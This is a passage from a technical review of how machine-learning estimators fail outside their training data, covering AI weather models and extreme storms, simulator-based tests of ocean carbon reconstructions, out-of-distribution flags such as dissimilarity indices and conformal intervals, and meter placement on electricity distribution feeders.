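- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only

They trained five models on each set and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger storms have lower pressure, and the pressure in each of these fell below 970 hectopascals, about Category 5 in ERA5.

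Models trained on the full record forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The control did about as well with a quarter of the data removed, so the loss of data does not explain why the models trained without strong cyclones failed. In those models' forecasts, storms stopped strengthening soon after passing 988 hectopascals and barely got below 980. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of those models' forecasts missed the rise to Category 5.

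The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, cyclone paths and the strength of weak cyclones. A developer relying on these ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer one model over another.

### Help from similar events elsewhere

The models trained without strong cyclones in one ocean did much better. They predicted that all the tested storms in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong cyclones there performed about as well as one trained on all the data.

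The model still did worse overall. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. That is plausible for the western Pacific, which supplied about half of the strong cyclones in the record, but less plausible for the North Atlantic, which has far fewer.

Similar events in the training data helped the model only if they worked in the same way. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms from higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help the model forecast a tropical cyclone. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, and the relationship between wind and pressure is different in the two kinds of storm.

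The second case in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a storm that hit Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square. The most in the training record for that area was 33. The AI model GraphCast still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers briefly retrained the model on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30, while its predicted winds and pressures stayed accurate.

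So GraphCast had used rainfall from other regions to predict the Dubai storm. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model couldn't have extrapolated from lighter local rain, because lowering the recorded rainfall both removes information and falsely teaches the model that even the strongest storms of this kind bring only 30 millimetres. Removing those storms and retraining from the beginning, as the cyclone study did, would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

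A model can underestimate extreme events even when its training data includes similar ones. The five heaviest storms of this type in GraphCast's test period brought more than 90 millimetres, but the model predicted 30 to 60, although its training data included a storm that brought 126. The researchers attribute part of the underestimate to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small, intense features.

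### A withheld hurricane that a model could reproduce

Some experiments of this kind succeed. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model, StormGen, on ten years of hourly rainfall in southeast Texas. They withheld the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the beginning of each withheld storm, asked for an extreme storm, and generated 32 possible continuations.

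For a typical removed storm, 34 percent of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its true peak. The share was not systematically lower for the most severe storms. For Harvey, the model received a single hour of rain and produced storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, while the record used for comparison lasts 71 hours.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet in two ways, so this result does not necessarily contradict the cyclone result. FourCastNet had to predict that a particular storm would become extreme, whereas StormGen was given that information in its instructions. Also, because the researchers removed extreme combinations, the training data could still contain storms that were just as intense but shorter. About 11 of the 32 continuations were close to the real storm, but a forecaster would not know which ones.

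Tsao and colleagues applied the method to two river catchments in the Houston area and checked the results against a separate set of flood responses that they had kept back. Twelve historical storms covered 60 percent of those responses, and adding generated storms raised the coverage to 76 percent. The new floods included combinations of peak flow and timing that were missing from the historical set.

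Weather models have also improved since FourCastNet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model FGN predicted cyclone positions better than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learns from a database of past cyclones, is a further improvement. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that its forecasts of track, intensity and size are as accurate as those leading operational models make a day or more later.

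For record-breaking weather in general, the findings conflict. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds that physics-based models do better, while *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds the reverse for record heat. The type of AI model may explain some of the difference, since Chalumeau and colleagues note that earlier evaluations mostly covered models that give a single forecast instead of a range.

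None of these comparisons shows how the newer models would perform without similar events in their training data, because a record at one place may be an ordinary value elsewhere, as in Dubai. To test this, researchers would have to remove the similar events and retrain the models, which the study of record heat also recommends.

### When the simulator has the same blind spot

A subsampling experiment can reveal only errors that arise in the simulated system. Suppose a developer simulates the four-house feeder with similar loads at houses 2, 3 and 4 every evening. A method that always divides the unmetered power equally will show almost no error. On the real street, a car may be charging at house 4, and the method will underestimate the voltage drop there by up to 2.5 percentage points. Tests of grid estimators have the same weakness when they use the simulator that supplied the training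 data.

Failure in such an experiment is therefore more informative than success. Hauck and colleagues gave both methods exact readings and the correct temperature and salinity everywhere, which no real ocean scientist has. The methods still got the trend wrong, so sampling the ocean as real ships do can be enough to cause a large error, though the 35 percent figure may not carry over to the real ocean. If the methods had got the trend right, that would have shown only that they work in an ocean like the simulated one.

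The problem is worse when a model has learned from simulators. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes a carbon-mapping model that developers first trained on complete simulated oceans and then adjusted with ship readings. During the adjustment, they could calculate errors only where ships had taken measurements, so the map still depends heavily on the simulators in places far from those measurements. If the developers tested the model on another run of one of those simulators, it could score well even where the simulators are wrong.

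### What agreement between simulators can establish

The usual answer to this objection is to use several simulators. *Quantifying errors in observationally-based estimates of ocean carbon sink variability* sampled 100 simulated oceans, 25 runs from each of four Earth system models. According to Hauck and colleagues, the neural network in that test exaggerated the Southern Ocean's swings from decade to decade by about 30 percent, and they also found an exaggeration in that ocean using a different ocean model. Since the models represent currents and marine life differently, the error is unlikely to come from a quirk of any one of them.

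But the 100 runs provide only four independent tests of errors in the models' equations, one per model, because runs of the same model differ in their simulated weather and climate but share its equations. Separate models can also share assumptions. The ten ocean models that Hauck and colleagues list agree closely on the trend in uptake, at between 0.34 and 0.50 billion tonnes per decade. Yet measurements of carbon in the deep ocean suggest that such models simulate 10 to 20 percent too little uptake, and Terhaar, Goris and colleagues (2024) likewise describe the models' uptake as systematically lower than estimates based on measurements.

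If simulators share an error in average uptake, that does not by itself invalidate a subsampling experiment, because researchers compare each reconstruction with the simulated uptake, whether or not that uptake is realistic. A missing process is a more serious problem. If ten simulators all supply monthly averages, none of the ten experiments includes the error from ships avoiding storms, so their agreement is not evidence that this error is small.

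Where measurements exist that the developers did not use, they can show which simulators to trust. *How well do global ocean approaches constrain local pCO2?* compared ten data-based reconstructions and ten ocean simulations with independent measurements from five large regions. The average bias of the reconstructions was within 5 microatmospheres in either direction, while the average bias of the simulations ranged from 1 to 15 microatmospheres too high. In those regions, the reconstructions were closer to the real ocean than many of the simulations were.

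If developers suspect that their simulators all lack something, they learn more by adding it to one simulator than by testing on ten more that lack it. Nissen and colleagues did this for the ocean by recording values every four hours. For the feeder, a developer could simulate the same evenings with and without the car at house 4 and compare the reconstruction errors.

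## Methods that flag inputs far from the training data

An experiment on a simulated grid can show how large a model's errors might be, but an operator also needs to know which current outputs to distrust. Several methods flag individual outputs. Some measure how far the model's inputs are from its training data, and others derive an uncertainty from the model itself. None of them needs the true value at the unmeasured place, so an operator can run them on a real grid, but without that value they can't detect every error.

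### Distance to the nearest training point

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index for models that draw environmental maps. It compares the predictors (the model's inputs) at a new place with those in the training data:

1. Divide each predictor by its standard deviation in the training data, so that metres and megawatt-hours become comparable.
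2. Multiply it by its importance in the model, for example by how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

In symbols, the distance between places a and b is

d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ [wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ) / σⱼ]² )

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of predictor j and wⱼ its importance. The index for a new place k is

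DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

where dₖ is the distance to the nearest training point and d̄ the average distance within the training data. An index of 0 means that some training point has exactly the same predictors.

Suppose a model estimates the largest voltage drop on a feeder from the cable length and the annual consumption on file. It has four training feeders, one for each combination of 200 or 400 metres with 80 or 120 megawatt-hours. The standard deviations are 100 metres and 20 megawatt-hours, and the importances are 4 and 3. Two feeders that differ only in length are then 4 × 200 / 100 = 8 units apart, and two that differ only in consumption are 3 × 40 / 20 = 6 apart. Those that differ in both are √(8² + 6²) = 10 apart. The average over the six pairs is 8. Here are three new feeders:

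| Feeder | Cable length | Annual consumption | Distance to nearest training feeder | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 m | 100 MWh | 5 | 0.63 |
| B | 500 m | 120 MWh | 4 | 0.50 |
| C | 500 m | 160 MWh | 7.2 | 0.90 |

Meyer and Pebesma use cross-validation to set the threshold above which an index value is too high. They calculate the index for every training point using the distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation group, because the model had to predict across that distance in the test. The threshold is the largest of these values after excluding outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The preprint, *Predicting into Unknown Space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020), used the 95th percentile instead.

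If the developer leaves out one training feeder at a time, the nearest remaining one is always 6 units away, so the threshold is 6 / 8 = 0.75. The area of applicability consists of all places at or below this threshold, so it includes feeders A and B but not C. The cross-validation error should hold there on average.

The area depends on which feeders the test leaves out together. If the developer leaves out both short feeders and then both long ones, the nearest remaining feeder is 8 units away, the threshold rises to 1, and feeder C falls inside the area. This test is harder, so the validation error will usually be larger too. A developer can therefore report a small error for a small area or a larger error for a larger area, and each figure is of little use without the other.

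### How well the area of applicability works

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area that the method classified as similar to the training data, and was considerably larger outside it. In one map with values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

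The index is less useful for ranking places inside the area. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to predict the size of the error there, it explained only 21 percent of the variation in error on average. The conditions were favourable, because the simulated values followed directly from variables the model had. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error where the predictors explain less, as with household loads.

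In their May 2026 comparison on simulated Amazon biomass, Linnenbrink and colleagues also calculated the errors using only places inside the area of applicability. The cross-validation errors were then closer to the true errors than they were over the whole map. Random splits gave a much smaller area of applicability than the other tests did, so the low error from random splits applied to only a small part of the map.

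The method also has technical weaknesses. Replacing a predictor with its logarithm makes no difference to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, but it changes the distances and therefore the area calculated from them. A high index also doesn't prove that the output is wrong, since the learned relationship may still hold in the new conditions. Even so, the method is in regular use. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) applied it to the Carpathians to find where a forest model's validation results could hold.

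### One similar case or many

Feeder B has a lower index than feeder A but weaker support, because only one training feeder lies within the threshold distance of B, while all four lie within that distance of A. If the one feeder near B had a faulty meter or an unusual household, the index would not reflect the problem.

Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the training points within the threshold distance. This local point density is 4 for feeder A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A density of zero means the place is outside the area of applicability.

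A test on a simulated map of Europe with 100 training points compared the two measures. Inside the area, density explained 74 percent of the variation in prediction error when the training points were random and 71 percent when they were clustered. The dissimilarity index explained 57 and 40 percent. Places inside the area with few similar training points had errors above the cross-validation estimate, and places with many had errors well below it.

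The random layout also shows how much a small unfamiliar region can raise the overall error. The cross-validation error was 0.05, but the true error over the whole map was 0.10. Inside the area of applicability, which covered 90 percent of the map, the true error was 0.044, so the error in the other 10 percent must have been roughly 0.3.

In a map of plant species in South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but a low density of training points, so the estimates there depended on only a few plots. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces the influence of a single neighbour in another way, by averaging the distance to the five nearest training points.

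A model's error can be large even for an input with many similar training points. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the main source of uncertainty may be a relevant predictor missing from the data, in which case neither distance nor density will reveal it. Brenning and Suesse add that the density depends on how a particular model weights its predictors, so they prefer to use it alongside a validation test rather than as a general part of one.

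### Gaussian process variance

Some models calculate an uncertainty along with each estimate. A Gaussian process assumes that values at similar places are correlated, with a correlation that weakens as the places become less alike. Geostatisticians call the method kriging when the places are points on a map. The variance at a new place x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first term is the variance before any readings, and the second is the part of that variance that the readings remove. K contains the covariances between the training points, k(x, X) contains those between the new place and the training points, and σ² is the variance of the meter error.

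An exact voltage reading at one house leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance at another house, where ρ is the correlation between the two voltages. Suppose the typical error without any reading is 5 volts. If the correlation is 0.9, 19 percent of the variance remains and the typical error falls to 2.2 volts. If the correlation is 0.1, 99 percent remains and the typical error is still almost 5 volts.

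The variance rises with distance from the data, as it should, but its formula uses only the positions of the readings, not their values, as Schumacher and colleagues note for kriging. Once the developer has fixed the correlations, two neighbouring meters that disagree by 10 volts give the same variance as two that agree. The error bars from weighted least squares also don't depend on the values of the readings when the measurement equations are linear.

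The result also depends on the assumed correlation. If the developer assumes that neighbouring houses have similar loads, a house next to a metered one gets a small variance, even when only one of the two is charging a car.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, usually with the same design and data but different random starting values. The average of their outputs is the estimate, and the spread is the measure of uncertainty. If the training data don't determine the answer, the models may give different answers.

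Disagreement between models gives a useful warning in the case of the earlier feeder, where houses 3 and 4 always drew equal power in the training data. The data fixed only the sum of their two coefficients, 1.75, and the true values are 0.75 and 1. If a developer trains linear models step by step from random starting values, each model keeps its initial difference between the two coefficients. One might end at 0.6 and 1.15, and another at 1.1 and 0.65. When house 4 alone draws 8 kilowatts, the first model predicts that it causes a voltage drop of 9.2 percent, and the second predicts 5.2 percent.

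If the developer adds a small penalty on large coefficients, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise, every model in the ensemble ends up close to 0.875 for both coefficients. They all predict a 7 percent drop for house 4, with almost no spread, but the true drop is 8 percent.

*Position* (2025) describes the same effect in neural networks. In its synthetic example, such a penalty kept an ensemble from learning the true curve in one region. The models agreed there, and the ensemble classified their shared error as noise, although the data contained almost none. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that an ensemble does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs, so developers have to test whether its members disagree in unfamiliar conditions.

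Deep ensembles did badly in one such test on graph neural networks, which several grid estimators use. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks had different parameters but computed nearly the same function. When the inputs moved away from the training data, the errors grew but the networks' predictions still agreed. The ensemble scored less than 3 percent better than a single network on a measure that penalizes both inaccuracy and overconfidence. On traffic-sensor data, a Gaussian process adapted to graphs gave much higher uncertainty estimates than the ensemble and scored better.

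The weather models trained without strong cyclones, which all missed Hurricane Lee's rise to Category 5, are another example of shared error.

Each tree in a random forest returns an average of training values, so its output stays constant beyond the edge of the data. The spread between the trees also stops growing there, however far away the new input is. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulated map, the pattern of this spread did not match the true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with them.

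### Stated uncertainty on sparse measurements

Recent tests on sparse measurements have had mixed results. In *Physical-Field Reconstruction from Sparse Observations* (2026), models generated many possible versions of a simulated physical field from 5 percent of its points. The versions differed most roughly where the error was largest. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Spatiotemporal Field Diffusion with Sparse Supervision* (2026) drew 100 versions for each case, and their spread increased with distance from the nearest observation.

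In the first of these studies, though, the observed points were a uniform sample of the field, so the unobserved points resembled the observed ones. The locations of electricity meters are rarely a uniform sample.

Very sparse data can also make a model far too confident. *Uncertainty Aware AFM-IR Hyperspectral Cube Reconstruction via Convolutional-Attentive Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) reconstructed infrared images of a particle and estimated a typical error for each unobserved point. The true value should have been within two typical errors of the prediction 95.4 percent of the time, but when the model had only 0.1 percent of the points, it was within that range 40 to 50 percent of the time.

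Rescaling raised the coverage to about 99 percent, which means the intervals were now too wide. With 1 percent of the points, the rescaled intervals were almost exactly right. To rescale the intervals for unmetered houses, an operator would first need readings from some of those houses.

Newer grid estimators also output uncertainty estimates. In *Bayesian Bias Learning-Enabled Probabilistic Voltage Estimation with Unknown Uncertainty Modeling of DERs*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model solar output as a mixture of several bell curves, with a separate probability that the panels produce nothing. This is more realistic than a single bell curve, but the neural network learns the mixture from past weather and power records, which don't include unregistered panels.

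*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) combines a neural network's first estimate with the readings. The certainty of the result comes from the matrix

HᵀR⁻¹H + W

where R contains the variances of the meter errors and W is the certainty that the network assigns to its own estimate. For any change in the null space of H, the first term is zero. If houses 3 and 4 are unmetered, the stated uncertainty about how they divide their load therefore comes entirely from the network. An overconfident network gives an overconfident result, and more accurate meters at the existing places wouldn't correct it.

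### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't rely on the model's own uncertainty. It measures the model's errors on readings kept out of training and uses them to set the width of the interval. In the simplest version, the developer:

1. sets aside some readings, say 99, for calibration
2. calculates the size of the model's error on each
3. sorts the errors and, for a 90 percent interval, takes the 90th smallest
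4. adds and subtracts that number from every new estimate

If the 90th smallest error is 3 volts, every interval is the estimate plus or minus 3 volts. The method works with any model, even a bad one, because a bad model gets wide intervals.

The guarantee of at least 90 percent coverage requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. A house drawn at random from the same population as the calibration houses meets this condition, but a house from a group that operators never meter generally doesn't.

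Suppose 90 percent of the errors at metered houses are below 3 volts, but only half of those at unmetered houses are. If 20 percent of houses have meters, the real coverage over the grid is

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58 percent

and the calibration readings give no sign of it.

The condition is hard to meet with environmental sensors. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that measurements from different snow stations and successive days are related, so the guarantee may hold only approximately. The ordinary method ignores such links, which can be strong. *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) reports that at 723 US monitors of fine particles, location accounted for 67 percent of the variance that the model left unexplained, and errors remained related over distances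 of around 460 kilometres.

How often the intervals fail depends on how the test cases differ from the calibration cases:

- At air-quality stations that supplied no training data, the intervals in *OmniST* (2026) covered 91.5 percent of the values, against a target of 90.
- According to *Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift* (2026), earlier work measured 82.2 percent against the same target when the inputs had shifted, so the intervals missed almost twice as often as they should have.
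- Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, found coverage substantially below target when he calibrated air-quality sensors in spring and used them in autumn, or calibrated in one year and used them in another.

The *OmniST* result is encouraging for a new station in an existing network, but it is weaker evidence about places where no agency would put a station. Coverage also counts a miss of 0.1 volts the same as a miss of 10 volts, so none of these percentages measures how often the methods missed large errors.

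When only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can weight the calibration errors to match the new mix. This restored the coverage in the 82.2 percent case, but like other kinds of weighting, it needs some calibration cases of every kind. Choi's method allows the pollution levels themselves to change but assumes that the sensors respond to a given level as they did before. It still fell short between seasons.

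### Two houses with the same records

All of these methods have difficulty when the important difference isn't in the records. Suppose houses 3 and 4 on the four-house feeder have no meters, and their records show the same annual consumption, floor area and connection, but the owner of house 4 has installed a 7-kilowatt car charger without telling anyone.

This evening the two usual meters read 12 and 2 kilowatts. House 2 is empty, and the model correctly estimates its load as zero. Houses 3 and 4 therefore share 10 kilowatts. The model assigns them 5 kilowatts each because their records are identical, so it estimates a voltage drop of 9.25 percent at house 4. House 3 actually draws 1 kilowatt and house 4 draws 9, so the drop is 10.25 percent, above the 10 percent limit.

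The two houses have the same dissimilarity index and the same local point density. If the training data include many houses with similar records, both measures will rate the two houses as similar to the training data. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn more generally that when a model lacks an important predictor, a place can look familiar in the available data even though different relationships apply there.

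A Gaussian process that uses these records gives both houses the same estimate and variance. Adding their positions on the street would make the outputs differ, but not because of the charger. Ensemble members also receive identical inputs for the two houses. If few houses in the training data had hidden chargers, the members can all learn the equal split, so their predictions agree.

Conformal prediction can account for hidden chargers if the calibration houses are a random sample and some of them have one. Even then, its coverage guarantee holds only on average over all houses. If 5 percent of houses have an unregistered charger, 90 percent intervals can miss at every one of those houses on a charging evening and still meet their target.

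A null-space map, which uses only the positions of the meters and the network model, marks the individual loads of houses 3 and 4 as undetermined. If the operator doesn't assume that house 2 is empty, the possible voltage drop at house 4 ranges from 5.5 to 10.5 percent, which includes the true value. The map doesn't detect the charger, because it would look the same if both houses were drawing 5 kilowatts and the model were exactly right.

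If the transformer's reading is among the predictors and the charger pushes it above anything in the training data, the dissimilarity index rises for the whole feeder. But the index wouldn't show which house had the charger, and on a feeder with 100 homes, an extra 7 kilowatts may fall within the normal variation.

### When every load has a meter but the conditions are new

Distance measures can flag inputs that the null-space map misses. In the earlier feeder example, every house has a power meter, and the model learned the voltage drop at house 4 from recordings in which houses 3 and 4 had equal loads. The four loads are observable, so the null space contains only zero and the map shows no gap.

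Suppose the loads at houses 3 and 4 were always equal during the recording and spread evenly between 0 and 8 kilowatts. House 4 then draws 8 kilowatts while house 3 draws nothing. Each value is within its recorded range, so the input would pass a check of minimums and maximums, but the combination is new. The nearest training case has 4 kilowatts at both houses. If the two predictors have equal importance and the other loads are unchanged, the dissimilarity index is 1.5. With a year of closely spaced training cases, the threshold would be far lower.

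The model's estimate is 1 percentage point too low in this case. The null-space map can't reveal this error because it describes what the meters determine about the loads, and the error is in what the model learned about the cable. An operator therefore has reason to run both checks.

### The flags compared

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity index | Predictors, their importance and the cross-validation groups | New values, gaps and new combinations | Differences missing from the records; a lone or faulty neighbour |
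| Local point density | The same | Places with few similar training cases | Differences missing from the records |
| Gaussian process variance | Assumed correlations and the positions of readings | Places weakly correlated with any reading | Wrong assumptions about correlation |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained models | Cases where the models learned different answers | Errors that all the models share |
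| Conformal interval | Calibration readings exchangeable with the new cases | The usual size of the errors in that population | Places unlike the calibration cases; which houses the interval misses |
| Null-space map | Meter positions and a correct network model | Loads and voltages that the readings leave undetermined | Whether the estimate is wrong; errors in what the model learned |

Combining methods can cover some of these gaps. In chemistry, *Explicit applicability domain calculations* (2026) found that checking how similar a compound is to the training data can help show when conformal intervals are less reliable. A grid operator could similarly use an interval only for feeders inside the area of applicability. This wouldn't help with the unregistered charger, because house 4 is inside that area.

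### What to do with a flagged feeder

Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing a map's predictions only inside the area of applicability. That is sensible for a published map, but an operator has to decide whether to slow car charging even on parts of a street outside that area, so it needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the model.

An operator can use physical bounds to decide whether a flagged feeder needs action. If the highest possible voltage drop is 9.75 percent, as with the 7-kilowatt fuses in the earlier example, the feeder stays within the limit and the operator can leave it alone, even though the loads are unknown. If the range of possible drops crosses the limit, the decision depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Slowing the chargers for an hour does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the operator can act on the worst case. A new cable is expensive, so it makes sense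 to measure the loads before installing one.

The bounds also help when there are too many flags. In a country where 6 percent of customers have a smart meter, a null-space map will flag the individual load of nearly every home. Most of those gaps don't matter for the voltage limit, so the operator can start with the feeders whose possible voltages go furthest past the limit.

The remedy depends on which method flagged the input. If a feeder is outside the area of applicability, adding training data from similar feeders may be enough to bring it inside. That data can't determine tonight's loads at houses 3 and 4, however. To determine those, the operator needs another reading on the same feeder or a reliable fact about the houses, such as an electrician's report that one of them has a charger.

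Flagged feeders should also stay in the operator's reports. Suppose 300 of 1,000 feeders are outside the area of applicability and the cross-validation error is 1 volt. An accurate report would give the expected error as about 1 volt on the other 700 feeders and unknown on the 300. Even the figure for the 700 is an average, and some of those feeders may have unregistered chargers.

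## Choosing new measurements to test the unmeasured part

An operator that has to report the error for 300 feeders as unknown can learn it only by taking new readings. It can rarely afford an instrument on every feeder, so it has to choose where to measure, and the best site depends on what the reading is for.

### One new meter, four aims

Suppose the operator of the four-house feeder buys one more power meter. The transformer reads 12 kilowatts and house 1 reads 2, so houses 2, 3 and 4 together use 10. House 2 has a workshop, and the forecast of its load has a typical error of 3 kilowatts. The typical error is 1 kilowatt for houses 3 and 4.

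A meter at any of the three houses raises the rank from 2 to 3, so the choice of house doesn't matter for observability. The operator would need a second meter to reach 4.

House 2 is the best place for the meter if the aim is a low average error in the loads. A meter there reduces the typical error at houses 3 and 4 to 0.7 kilowatts each. With the meter at house 4 instead, houses 2 and 3 would each still have a typical error of 0.95 kilowatts.

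House 4 is the better site for catching voltage violations. With these totals, the voltage drop there can exceed 10 percent only when house 4 draws more than 8 kilowatts, so a reading of 8 kilowatts or less proves that the feeder is within its limit. A meter at house 2 proves this only while the workshop draws at least 1 kilowatt.

To test the model, the operator should choose the new meter's site at random. The operator must also compare the meter's reading with the model's estimate before adding the reading to the inputs, because after that the estimate will match the reading however bad the model is.

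### Adding the meter that helps most

Most placement methods aim for accuracy. Paruta, Pidancier and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Placement of Measurement Devices on Distribution Grids*, add one meter at a time:

1. Choose a load for every node, calculate the voltages and currents, and treat them as the truth.
2. For each possible site, simulate forecasts and meter readings with random errors, run the state estimation many times, and record how widely the results spread.
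3. Put a meter at the site that brings the worst spread closest to the accuracy target.
4. Repeat with the remaining sites until every node and line meets the target.

They tried this on a model of part of Geneva's grid, with 10 medium-voltage and 75 low-voltage nodes. With forecasts and one voltage reading at the top of the grid, the estimates of 51 voltages and 23 currents missed their targets. Five meters were enough to meet the voltage target everywhere, and eight to meet the current target. One node, where 11 lines branch off, was in both sets.

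The method is popular because it is fast. Paruta and colleagues left out the 43 nodes at the ends of lines, since a meter one node upstream measures the flow in every connected line and is at least as useful. That left 42 sites and about 210 trials, which took roughly 40 minutes. Testing every set of five sites would take 850,668 trials, or almost five months at 15 seconds each.

A greedy method is fast but can miss the best set of meters, because two meters may be valuable only together. *Comparison of Bounds for Optimal PMU Placement for State Estimation* (Picallo, Anta and De Schutter, 2019) calculates limits on how well the best set could perform. An operator can use such limits to judge how much accuracy might be lost by using a fast method.

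The simulated forecasts are a more serious weakness for our purpose. They are centred on the true loads, with independent errors of typically 20 percent. Paruta and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong temperature forecast would push the errors for all electrically heated buildings in the same direction. Their method places meters to reduce the simulated random errors, so it does not favour locations where the forecast is systematically wrong. The number of meters also depends on the assumed loads, since one load pattern required 16 meters and another 21 for the same accuracy target.

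### Alarms that no violation should escape

An operator that only wants to know whether a limit is broken may need fewer instruments. The 8-kilowatt mark at house 4 is an alarm threshold, because no violation is possible while the reading stays below it. Some alarms will be false. For example, if house 4 draws 8.5 kilowatts and house 3 draws nothing, the voltage drop is 9.75 percent, which is still allowed.

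Buason, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Sensor Placement Approach for Detecting Voltage Violations in Distribution Systems*, choose sensor sites and alarm thresholds together by solving a two-level optimization problem. The upper level minimizes the number of voltage sensors and false alarms. For each candidate, the lower level calculates the most extreme voltages that could occur anywhere in the system while all sensors stay within their thresholds and all loads stay within a stated range. If any of those voltages breaks a limit, the candidate fails.

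On a feeder with a single line, the answer is one sensor at the far end, with its threshold at the voltage limit itself. Two sensors were enough for each of two larger test grids:

| | 33 nodes | 141 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower voltage limit (share of nominal) | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| First thresholds | 0.9195 and 0.9185 | 0.929 and 0.9295 |
| False alarms | 7.6 percent | 66.6 percent |
| Thresholds after tuning | 0.9163 and 0.9161 | 0.9213 and 0.9201 |
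| False alarms after tuning | 1.34 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Missed violations in the samples | none | none |

The first thresholds are strict because the method uses a conservative approximation of the power-flow equations. Tuning then loosens them until one more step would miss a violation among the sampled loads. The tuned thresholds miss no violations in thousands of samples, but the optimisation no longer ensures this.

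The thresholds' guarantee also depends on the load range. Loads varied between 50 and 150 percent of their nominal values, except at two nodes with solar panels. A house with a nominal load of 2 kilowatts that adds a 7-kilowatt charger can reach 450 percent, where the guarantee no longer applies.

Fixed thresholds also treat each sensor separately, although two readings together can rule out a violation that neither rules out alone. Zhang and colleagues, whose voltage certificates use all the readings at once, compared the two approaches on a simulated 56-node grid, giving each approach eight meters. Of 1,440 moments, 17 had a real violation. Their method certified every moment except those 17, while thresholds of Buason's type left 58 uncertified. Their method took 0.7 seconds to compute, whereas checking thresholds is instant.

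In the same test, Zhang and colleagues also tried an intuitive rule for choosing sites, which puts the meters at the nodes with the highest and lowest past voltages. It left 107 cases at single nodes uncertified, compared with 45 for their own method. Only 40 of the 107 were real violations. But their method chooses sites from past voltages at every node, so it needs meters that have already recorded those voltages, even if they report them late. An operator with smart meters at 6 percent of its customers doesn't have such a record.

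Alarms can also be based on probability. In *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (2026), an alarm goes off when the estimated chance of a voltage violation reaches 50 percent. On one test feeder, a rival method caught more violations, but its false-alarm rate was 0.31 percent, three times that of the paper's method. At that rate, an operator checking 100 healthy nodes every 15 minutes would get about 30 false alarms a day.

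### When switches change the layout

Operators sometimes open one switch and close another, so that part of a grid gets its power by a different route. Buason and colleagues tested three layouts of the 33-node grid. When each layout was treated separately, the first two needed two sensors each and the third needed one, at partly different nodes. Three sensors at fixed nodes covered all three layouts, with each layout using its own thresholds.

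The operator then has to know which layout is in use. In *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems*, Elsherif, Azimian and Pal (2026) place sensors both to identify the layout and to estimate the voltages. They used a model of a 240-node medium-voltage grid in the US Midwest whose nine switches allow 84 layouts.

For the layout, the algorithm adds the sites whose current readings best distinguish one switch setting from another. For the voltages, it adds sites until every unmetered node has a correlation of at least 0.98 with a metered one. It does this for daytime and evening hours, then checks the result against night data. The daytime data led to seven sites, and the night data led to an eighth.

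With sites chosen only for voltage estimation, the model identified the layout correctly in 88 to 91 percent of cases. Sites chosen only for the layout didn't represent the voltages well enough. With the eight combined sites, the model identified the layout correctly in more than 99.9 percent of cases and kept the average voltage error within 0.04 percent.

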